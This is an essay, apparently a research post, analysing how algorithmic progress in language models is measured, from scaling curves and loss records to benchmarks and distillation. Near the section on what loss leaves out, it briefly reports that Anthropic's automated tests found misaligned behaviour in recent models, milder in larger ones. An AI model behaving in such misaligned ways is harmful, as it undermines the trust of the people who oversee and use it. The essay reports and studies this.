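Because the gains multiply, each improvement's share is its share of the logarithm of the total gain. Two improvements account for 88% of the total. The reconstructed gain of 3,360-fold over the eleven years from 2012 averages 2.1-fold a year. The trend gives a gain of 22,000-fold, about 6.5 times as large as this reconstruction.

The total is much less certain than the shares make it seem. The first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimated a total gain of 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year (123% annual growth), and the 2026 conference abstract still gives that total. The latest version also includes larger LSTMs and lowers the transformer's contribution from 725-fold to 352-fold, although the gaps measured in the small experiments changed by only a few points. When the researchers varied their assumptions, the total ranged from 485-fold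 to 35,860-fold.

This sensitivity arises because a small difference in slope compounds over a long extrapolation. The 2023 level of compute is more than five and a half powers of ten above 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Over that distance, the gap grows about 85-fold if it grows 2.2-fold with each power of ten, and about 175-fold if it grows 2.5-fold. Those two slopes are hard to distinguish using small experiments.

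### Rising gains without new software

The compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, measured software progress continues for years after the transformer's invention. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025, and nobody improves the software in between. An analyst who compares each year's best model with an LSTM will still find another tenfold gain over those seven years, or about 1.4-fold a year.

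The choice of reference can remove this growth. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency gain of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2-fold when measured against ordinary transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the benefit of mixture of experts as constant.

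A statistical estimate can avoid this mistake. Published transformers vary in both size and date, so if later ones with the same compute were no better, a regression should show no progress. But Ho and colleagues used the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers, so their formula can account for a steeper transformer curve only through its date terms. Ho has largely accepted this point.

In the first version of the paper, the gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold if compute follows its historical path. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares this with a 155-fold gain if every training run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case (3.5-fold growth a year) and about every 13 months in the second (1.9-fold).

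The paper's discussion gives an even lower figure of 20-fold at 10^18 FLOP. That is hard to reconcile with the 26-fold advantage it reports for the transformer at about a thirtieth of that compute, so 155-fold fits its curves better. With either figure, most of the progress at fixed compute comes from the one-time switch to transformers. The scale-independent changes come to about 2.6-fold, or 13% a year over those eight years.

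Mixture of experts may also be a scale-dependent improvement. Forethought cites two later studies in which the architecture's advantage over an ordinary transformer keeps growing with compute. The estimated advantage is 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Using 7-fold instead of 2-fold for mixture of experts would raise the 2023 total from 3,360-fold to about 11,800-fold, much closer to the 22,000-fold trend. However, Gundlach and colleagues consider the better mixture-of-experts recipes too recent for the period they study.

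### Holding compute constant

Measuring a technique's benefit after compute has grown can overstate how fast software would improve without larger training runs. Davidson, who asks whether AI research could accelerate itself on a fixed stock of chips, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts. Suppose it improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold at 10^25, and researchers discover it when the largest runs use 10^22 FLOP. A company that measures the benefit after scaling up to 10^25 records a 4-fold gain, but part of that gain depends on the thousandfold increase in compute since the discovery.

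The usual calculation gave a gain of 3.3 in his invented example of 2025 and 2026 software. His correction changes one step. The company trains a smaller model with its 2026 software, using only the 10^25 FLOP it used to train its best 2025 model. It then uses the 2025 scaling curve to find how much compute the old software would need to match this smaller model. If that is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the corrected gain is 2.5.

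The constant-compute gain compares the two curves at the capability that the new software reaches with the old amount of compute. This capability lies between the levels used for the catch-up gain and the counterfactual gain. In the earlier example with crossing curves, the catch-up gain is 10, the constant-compute gain is 16, and the counterfactual gain is 100.

Davidson expects the correction to be small for AI companies because he thinks they measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. With his numbers, the usual yearly calculation overstates the constant-compute gain by a third. If the slope and the compute both change evenly over the year and the company measures each quarter separately, the four measurements together overstate the gain by only about 7%. A comparison that reaches back to 2017 needs a far larger correction.

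### Two sizes of GPT-2

A second set of experiments tested whether the effect of smaller improvements depends on scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, changing one component at a time. They divided 50,000 by the number of steps a modified model took to reach the unmodified model's final loss. If it never reached that loss, they used the modified model's own best loss as the target.

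Three of the changes affect attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones. One is FlashAttention. The other two are multi-query attention, which stores less information about earlier tokens, and sparse attention, which relates each token to only some of the earlier ones.

| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
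| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three of the above | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The researchers call the first three changes compute-independent because they helped, or at least did no harm, at both model sizes. They call the last two compute-dependent because they hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one.

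The numbers support these labels only weakly. The combined gain from the three "independent" changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so it depended strongly on scale. The larger model's gains for multi-query and sparse attention also conflict with the losses published beside them. Both variants reached a lower loss than the unmodified model, so their gains should be at least 1 by the study's definition. The two model sizes differ in compute by little more than a factor of two, and the runs stopped after a twelfth of the steps needed for full training. Such short runs could easily favour changes that speed up only the early part of training.

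The gains here nearly multiply, unlike those in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations. Multiplying the smaller model's separate gains gives 3.65, and the measured gain for the combination is 3.48. The overlap between improvements may therefore depend on which ones a researcher combines.

For larger innovations, Sanderson and colleagues relied on published results. They put the gain from the transformer at 20- to 50-fold, based on translation systems, and the gain from mixture of experts at 7- to 11-fold. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), by a member of the team, attributes "perhaps ~99%" of the historical gain to compute-dependent advances. On a logarithmic scale, the compute-dependent share in the team's own estimates is 86% to 89%, almost the same as Gundlach and colleagues' 88%. The transformer dominates both lists, so this agreement is less impressive than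 it looks.

### Multiplying yearly gains

Forecasters often multiply yearly estimates, so that a 3-fold gain each year becomes 27-fold over three years. This works if the curves are parallel. Otherwise, each yearly figure applies to a different level of capability.

Take three generations of software, A, B and C, and a model of loss L. The long comparison breaks down exactly into two steps:

C_A(L) / C_C(L) = [C_A(L) / C_B(L)] × [C_B(L) / C_C(L)]

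Both steps on the right compare the software at the same loss. A chain of counterfactual gains instead measures the first step at the loss of the model trained with B and the second at the lower loss of the model trained with C.

The curves from the earlier example show how large the difference can be. Suppose B's curve is steeper than A's and C's is steeper than B's, with an exponent ratio of 1.2 and a crossing at 10^16 FLOP in each case. A developer trains a model with B using 10^21 FLOP, and A would need 10^22 FLOP to match it. The developer later trains a model with C using 10^26 FLOP, and B would need 10^28 FLOP to match that one. The two gains, 10 and 100, multiply to 1,000. But A would need about 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP to match the last model directly, a gain of 25,000. The direct gain is larger because the gain from A to B, which was 10 when the developer measured it, is 250 at the last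 model's level of capability.

The error can also go the other way. In an analogy from an online discussion, a farm grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after. Multiplying the three gains gives 1,000, but the farm grows only ten times as much fruit. Some software improvements may similarly help the models of their time but stop mattering once developers train larger models or want different capabilities. Filtering the training text may be an example. Forethought cites a study in which filtering improves small training runs but harms runs with enough compute, which do best with all the text.

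The transformer and the better split between parameters and text are the best-established improvements, and they don't fit the analogy because both gain value with scale. Better data and post-training are more likely to fit it. Without a direct comparison at the latest capability level, an estimate made by multiplying yearly gains together could be too high or too low.

### How much is left for everything else?

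The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues omits better training text, better tokenizers and many smaller inventions, yet several of its variants come close to explaining the whole 22,000-fold trend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes this puzzle and suggests that small errors elsewhere in the accounting may explain it. Matching the trend only weakly confirms the reconstruction anyway, because the trend is so uncertain.

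The paper measures loss, so it leaves out post-training. Forethought thinks the gain from reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too. A model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models improve less before they level off. Nobody has yet measured how this gain depends on compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues from the small scale-independent gains that changes to the core learning method, apart from the transformer itself, have probably saved less than 10-fold in compute since 2018, or about 30% a year. This estimate allows 2- to 3-fold for mixture of experts, less than 1.5-fold for five other changes and another 2-fold for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out.

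On this view, most other progress came from better data, the ability to handle long texts, and code that suits particular chips. As a plausibility check, the post splits the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from the learning method, 2.5-fold from better use of the chips and 8-fold from data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that the explanation is possible.

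The post raises more doubts about a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that software efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year. At that rate, it would improve about 16,000-fold in seven years. The post suggests that the guess may count some gains twice. A company that buys more chips may lose efficiency because they are harder to coordinate, then write better code to recover it. It may count the recovery as software progress and the new chips as extra compute. But Amodei was describing the rate in 2025 and thought progress had sped up, so extending that rate back over seven years may be unfair to him.

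The GPT-2 speedrun's 31-fold gain over a 2019 transformer challenges the 10-fold ceiling more directly. The whole gain came at one small scale and on fixed text, so neither growth in compute nor better data can explain it. Tuning for one target explains part of it, but *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that most of the improvement in a medium-sized version of the speedrun came from scaling up innovations from the small one. Gundlach and colleagues' short list, which ends in 2023, probably understates how much software can improve at constant compute.

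## What counts as the same capability?

These gains compare two amounts of compute at the same capability, so an analyst first has to choose how to measure capability. Two models that are equal on one measure can differ greatly on another, so the same pair of models can have a different efficiency gain for each measure.

Suppose an older model took 10^24 FLOP to train. With later software, a developer needs 2 × 10^23 FLOP to match its loss, 10^22 to match its score on a mathematics test and 5 × 10^23 to match its knowledge of obscure facts. The catch-up gain is therefore 5 for loss, 100 for mathematics and 2 for obscure facts. Matching the old model on all three takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the overall catch-up gain is 2, the smallest of the separate gains. The overall counterfactual gain is instead the largest of the separate gains, because a developer using old software to match a later model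 on every measure needs as much compute as the hardest measure requires. This gain is infinite if the old software could never match the later model on one of the measures.

Ho's 2024 essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* illustrates how the measured pace of progress in language models depends on which capability is tracked. Loss on standard test texts fell fairly steadily, while the amount of text a model could process at once grew slowly until about 2022 and then rose sharply after FlashAttention appeared. Even switching from one standard test text to another could change the measured rate.

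*Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026) compares language models trained from scratch with the smallest GPT-2. After fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers, OpenAI's weights consistently did better on a held-back test judged by another language model. A speedrun record for reaching a loss of 3.28 therefore doesn't show how much compute it would take to replace GPT-2 for every purpose.

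### OpenAI's loss record

Loss has an advantage over exam-style tests, which models can memorise. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that training text often contains public test questions or close variants, so rising scores increasingly reflect memorisation. OpenAI instead measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data.

Pachocki's November 2026 record uses such a dataset and covers 13 models. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

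For most of the time in between, the loss barely moved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that other ways of fitting the trend give factors from 4 to 10.

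Research didn't necessarily speed up sevenfold. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the default explanation should be a backlog. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up the text-prediction stage of training for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. A model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, then combined those two years of research, and OpenAI followed it with larger runs on compute it already had. gw does not claim to know that this happened.

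The backlog explains the shape of the curve well. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, a little less than twice the earlier rate. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the delayed improvements. Pachocki writes that a similar burst of advances in this stage of training could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

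### Why the record gives no effective compute

Neither explanation gives a figure for effective compute, because the published chart plots loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would help, but it would still mix the effects of larger runs and better software. To separate them, an analyst also needs the scaling curve for one fixed set of old software, measured on the same code.

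Without that curve, almost any answer is possible. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761. Suppose GPT-4o's software followed a scaling curve with γ = 0.15, the exponent from the 2022 formula. If its irreducible loss on this code is 0.3, matching Astra would have taken 6 times GPT-4o's compute. If it is 0.6, matching Astra would have taken about 70 times, and if it is 0.7, more than 3,000 times. Dividing these figures by the actual growth in compute would give the software's share, but OpenAI hasn't published that growth. If Astra used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, the results range from software getting worse to software improving more than 300-fold.

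Token length matters too, because a longer token contains more text and is harder to predict. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokens averaged 4.0 characters and the new ones 4.2. A model with a loss of 0.90 per old token would then have a loss of 0.945 per new token, even though it predicts the text equally well. That increase is more than five times the whole fall from GPT-4 to o3. An uncorrected switch to longer tokens would therefore make progress in the years after GPT-4 look slower than it was and exaggerate the later acceleration. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem.

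OpenAI also acknowledges that it has little held-out data. All the models predict the same text, so an unusually hard or easy sample affects them in similar ways. Comparisons between them should therefore be more accurate than the individual figures, but a small sample of one company's code can still favour some models over others. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out. One possible cause of such an artefact is that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code faster than on other text.

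### Anthropic's record

Anthropic's record, which Kaplan published two weeks later, allows a partial check. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Loss, on the developer's own scale | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
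| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so we can compare the shapes of their curves but not individual values, such as a Claude model's 0.25 and an OpenAI model's 0.76. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell roughly twice as fast, at about 0.043 a year, to the internal model of November 2026. Part of that speed-up may come from the dates, because internal models are dated on the chart from when Anthropic has them, and released models from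 when customers get them.

According to Techkoll, METR also finds a milder acceleration at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was so flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This fits the idea of a backlog at OpenAI. It also suggests that a backlog at one company doesn't fully explain the acceleration, because Anthropic's loss seems to have started falling faster too.

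### What loss leaves out

Kaplan sees three drawbacks to using loss to set limits on AI development, and two of them also apply to using it to measure software progress.

The most serious problem is that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved models while hardly changing their loss. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points on Anthropic's index. With γ = 0.15 again, the difference in loss corresponds to only a few per cent more compute. The difference in index points corresponds to more than a year of progress at the frontier, which the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* equates to roughly 26-fold growth in effective compute. The second figure is rough because Anthropic's index isn't identical to Epoch AI's, but the two results are still very far apart.

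The two measures can rank models differently. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower index score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum.

Another drawback is that a developer can easily make the loss look worse, by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by letting the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Customers don't pay for low loss, so they wouldn't complain. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite, because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, but it can be as capable as any other model. This is a smaller worry for existing records than for future ones, because nobody was trying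 to stay under a limit when they trained the existing models.

The remaining drawback Kaplan raises is a safety risk. A limit on loss could lead developers to train smaller models and then use much more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may produce worse-behaved models. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the larger ones showed rarer or milder misaligned behaviour, though he calls this evidence preliminary.

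#### Two accelerations, in different years

Progress also appears to speed up at different times depending on whether it is measured by loss or by a benchmark index. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread of posts, looks at each company separately and finds that frontier ECI scores began rising twice as fast in 2024 because of OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in 2024. An effective-compute series for OpenAI would therefore show an acceleration in 2024 if it were based on the ECI, and in 2026 if it were based on loss.

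METR expected the fall in loss in 2026 to come with a matching break in the ECI or its own capability index, but found none in either. Three of its researchers suggested an explanation in a note of 5 December 2026. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more output tokens before they answer. Both indexes let models write at length, so improvements in this ability can raise scores while the loss stays the same. If OpenAI's progress came from this ability in one period and from better text prediction in another, the indexes could rise steadily while the loss fell in bursts. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports.

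### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov estimated how much AI progress is missed by measuring only loss. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each one, he measured the loss of the base model (the model before post-training), correcting for differences in tokenizers and using only text written after every model's training data cutoff. He then used linear regression to predict the ECI score from the base model's loss and the release date.

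At a fixed loss, the ECI score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first figure is 52% of the second, with an interval from 35% to 75%, so roughly half of the progress in these models is not measured by their loss.

An estimate based on loss would leave out the same half of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale of compute. Suppose a year of progress on the index were worth a 25-fold increase in effective compute. The 52% that happens at fixed loss would account for a factor of 5.3 and the rest for a factor of 4.7, so a loss-based estimate would be 4.7 instead of 25.

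Ivanov also tested Ord's worry about code by measuring loss on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material. The results correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to the 52%. This suggests that code is generally a reasonable test text, but OpenAI's own curve could still have the problem, because a single company may have changed its training mix abruptly.

The sample is small, and fits with fewer models, such as those from a single company, changed the estimate more, though never enough to rule out 52%. Ivanov isn't sure the estimate holds for closed models. The two Claude Sonnet models in the table suggest a faster rate for closed models, with a gain of 10.5 points in eight months at the same loss, or about 16 a year. But that pair spans Anthropic's move to reasoning models, a large one-time improvement that Ivanov's estimate leaves out because his sample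 starts after it. His estimate also can't separate the effect of better post-training methods from that of more post-training compute or tuning to the benchmarks behind the ECI.

### What benchmark scores add and distort

Benchmarks reflect the gains from post-training, and they are closer to what people use models for. But their scores have a ceiling, and near it a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in compute. On WinoGrande, the common-sense test that fixes the scale in the Rosetta Stone study, going from 50% to 51% takes about 1.3 times as much compute, while going from 98% to 99% takes about 66 times as much, based on the study's average relation between capability and compute. If the answer key is wrong for one question in a hundred, that error could look like an enormous efficiency gain. A similar problem occurs near the bottom of the range, where weak models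 all score about as well as guessing.

Analysts can avoid this by using only benchmarks in the middle of their range, or by combining many benchmarks as the ECI does. Neither solution deals with tuning to the test. Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and they can choose training data and reinforcement-learning tasks that resemble the questions. Questions and answers can also end up in the training text by accident, which is called contamination. Both problems get worse with time, because a benchmark's questions spread across the internet and developers can tune models only for tests that already exist.

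Tuning inflates both retrospective gains. In a catch-up comparison, a tuned model matches the old score with less compute than it would need to match the old model's general ability. In a counterfactual comparison, tuning raises the later model's score above its general ability, so the old software seems to need more compute to match that ability than it would. Even modest tuning matters because small changes in capability correspond to large changes in compute. If tuning accounts for a tenth of the yearly rise in frontier capability that the Rosetta Stone study measured, removing it would cut the study's central estimate from 6-fold to about 4.3-fold a year.

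A test that developers have not targeted offers some evidence on the size of the effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models on four measures. One was built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted this measure best, showing no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of task. The result may mean that the other measures overstate general progress, or only that models got better at long tasks with tools, a real improvement that WeirdML's rules exclude.

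Combining benchmarks also means deciding which ones to include. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares Anthropic's index with Epoch AI's and guesses that they diverge because Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks (in which the model works through many steps on its own), while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's. In September 2026, Epoch AI's index had GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. On Anthropic's index, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so the mix of benchmarks may not explain all of the difference.

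### Are the steps on a capability scale equal?

To say that AI is improving at a steady rate, or speeding up, we also need a scale on which each step stands for the same amount of improvement. Temperature has such a scale, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as going from 20 to 30. Nobody has shown that any measure of AI capability has one, and even a perfect benchmark that nobody has tuned for would face this objection.

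METR's time horizon, for example, is how long a person would take on tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated it from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

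The sceptical argument generalises this. If a test is relevant to the ability in question, its scores reliably show which of two models is better, but not by how much, because the relation between score and ability could follow many different curves. Statistical methods like the one behind the ECI get a scale with equal steps by assuming that every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Other curves may fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. If each benchmark can have a differently shaped curve, the data determine only the order of the models.

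New benchmarks add to the problem because their makers design them to separate the models available at the time. A linear trend in progress could then partly reflect how quickly people write harder tests. Loss has natural units, but equal reductions in loss needn't mean equal improvements in anything a user cares about.

#### Does converting scores to compute help?

Effective compute avoids much of this objection because a tenfold difference in FLOP means the same thing at any level. A direct catch-up comparison uses the capability score only to decide whether the later model is at least as good as the earlier one, which requires only the order of the scores. If the old software needs 10^23 FLOP to score 40 and the new software needs 10^22, the gain is a factor of 10, and it would still be 10 if every score of 40 were relabelled as 1,600.

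For a similar reason, stretching the capability scale doesn't change the rate at any one level. In the statistical estimates, the yearly gain is e^(g/k), where g is the improvement per year and k is the improvement per unit of log compute. Stretching the scale threefold near a given level triples both g and k there, so g/k stays the same.

The choice of score scale affects the result once an analyst extrapolates. Suppose old software scores 1 with 10^22 FLOP and 2 with 10^24, and a later model scores 3. The analyst draws a straight line through the two old points, with compute on a logarithmic axis, and extends it to the later model's score. Squaring the scores, or taking their logarithm, keeps the models in the same order but changes the compute at which the line reaches that score.

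| Scale | Old software at 10^22 FLOP | Old software at 10^24 FLOP | Later model | Compute the old software would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the score | 0 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10^26 FLOP |
| Square of the score | 1 | 4 | 9 | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |

The answers differ by a factor of more than 100, and the two old points give no reason to prefer one scale over another. More old models would help to choose a scale, because a straight line would fit them better on some scales than on others, but only over the range of compute that they cover. Fitting one formula to models of very different capability has the same problem, because it assumes that g and k stay constant across the whole scale.

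A counterfactual gain is easier to defend when measured in loss than in benchmark scores. Researchers have tested the scaling curve for loss over many orders of magnitude, while the linear relationship between ECI scores and log compute is based on a few small families of models. But a gain measured in loss leaves out much of the progress since 2024.

Converting to compute also can't settle which model is more capable when two measures rank models differently. GPT-4.5 predicts OpenAI's code better than o3 does, but o3 scores higher on the index. GPT-4.5 therefore has more effective compute than o3 by the first measure and less by the second, whichever earlier software is used as the unit.

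## Which gains count as software, and whose compute is counted?

To calculate effective compute, an analyst has to decide what counts as software and which compute to include. Suppose a company pays mathematicians to write thousands of worked solutions, trains a model on them, and matches an older model's mathematics score with a tenth of the compute. The software gain is tenfold if software includes training data, but there is no gain if software means only the network's design and training method, because these would still need the old amount of compute on the old text.

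Most published estimates cover only part of what counts as software in the broad sense. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) covers only improvements to finished models, which the other estimates mostly leave out.

| Study | Network design and training method | Choice of text | Synthetic data and distillation | Post-training | Prompts and tools |
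|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown; the GPT-2 speedrun | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | If it lowers loss on the test text | If it lowers loss on the test text | No | No |
| Patel and Han | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scher; *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Those the testers used |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2023 | No | For fine-tuning only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

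The capability measure largely determines which gains are counted. Text that teaches a model to solve equations may not help it predict Wikipedia articles, so a study based on Wikipedia loss can miss most of that text's benefit. The experiments Josephson describes use a single text collection for both training and testing, so they exclude any gains from better data.

Gains from better prompting are easy to miscount when comparing an old model with a new one. If an analyst uses the scores from the old model's release, the measured software progress includes better prompting. Retesting the old model with today's prompts excludes it, because both models then benefit from those prompts.

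### How much of the gain is better data?

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data explains a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Its main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which performs far better despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions similar to those in the benchmarks. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but the benchmarks don't include such questions.

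He also points to how much developers spend on data, since they would be unlikely to buy so much if it had no effect. The data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each have revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as he can tell most of it comes from big AI labs.

Millidge says he has no detailed measurements, and suggests getting them by training both a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on each year's data, with the same compute for every run. Patel and Han ran a similar experiment with recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the best newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the two gains combined.

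The two gains overlap, though, so their product, 44-fold, overstates the combined gain. Changing both text and recipe improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

Which text is better also depends on the test. One of the collections, the Pile, includes patents, legal opinions and computer code. Models trained on it did worse than models trained on the 2019 collection, probably because the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The result also may not hold for large models, since careful filtering can help small training runs and harm large ones. However, Patel and Han did not test synthetic text or text written by paid experts, the kinds of data Millidge stresses most.

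The main evidence against this comes from studies that try to exclude models trained on another model's outputs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* left out models known to be distilled and still found a gain of about 6-fold a year. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks data probably explains most software progress but, because of this evidence, is not convinced that the numbers support that explanation.

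This evidence is weaker than it looks, because analysts can exclude only the distillation they know about, and developers often don't disclose it. The remaining models also had better filtered text and more expert-written examples than their predecessors. So the result counts against distillation as the main cause of the gains, but we can infer little from it about data in general.

### Adding the teacher's compute

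In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

Training the student, DistilBERT, took about 1/33 as much compute as training BERT. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT. If BERT took 100 units of compute, the developer used 103 units in total to get DistilBERT. That is slightly more than the better model, BERT, took on its own, so there is no saving when both are counted.

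A teacher can train many students. With the same figures, if the teacher's compute is divided equally among them, the saving grows with the number of students.

| Students per teacher | Compute per student, as a share of the teacher's | Saving compared with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103% | None |
| 10 | 13% | 7.7-fold |
| 100 | 4% | 25-fold |
| Teacher's compute left out | 3% | 33-fold |

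All of these savings are slightly too high because the student is a little less capable than BERT. A fair comparison would use a BERT-style model trained from scratch to 97% of BERT's level, which would have taken less compute than BERT.

The teacher also has to process the text that the student learns from. This takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, while training the student takes about 6. DistilBERT's teacher had 1.67 times as many parameters as the student, so running it adds about 56% to the student's training compute. If the 3% leaves this out, the true figure is 4.7% and the saving falls from 33-fold to 21-fold, even before counting the teacher's own training. With a teacher ten times the student's size, running the teacher would take more than three times as much compute as training the student.

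Whether to count the compute used to train the teacher depends on the question. An estimate of how much compute a new company needs, when it can already use a strong model, should leave it out. A measure of whether researchers have learned to build capability with less compute should include it, because otherwise the measured gain rises whenever a company trains a bigger teacher.

#### Synthetic data and experiments

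Synthetic data raises the same issue, because a model has to generate it. In a hypothetical example, a model with 300 billion parameters generates 1 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on those tokens in a single pass, which takes 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third as much. If the developer keeps only a quarter of the generated text and still trains on 1 trillion tokens, generation takes about 13 times as much compute as training. As Epoch AI notes, analysts typically count only the smaller model's compute, so the compute they leave out appears as an efficiency gain.

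The method for producing good synthetic text counts as software, and the operations used to run it count as compute. An estimate of software gains that includes the method's benefit but ignores that compute will be too high. However, a developer can reuse the text to train many models, just as it can reuse a teacher model.

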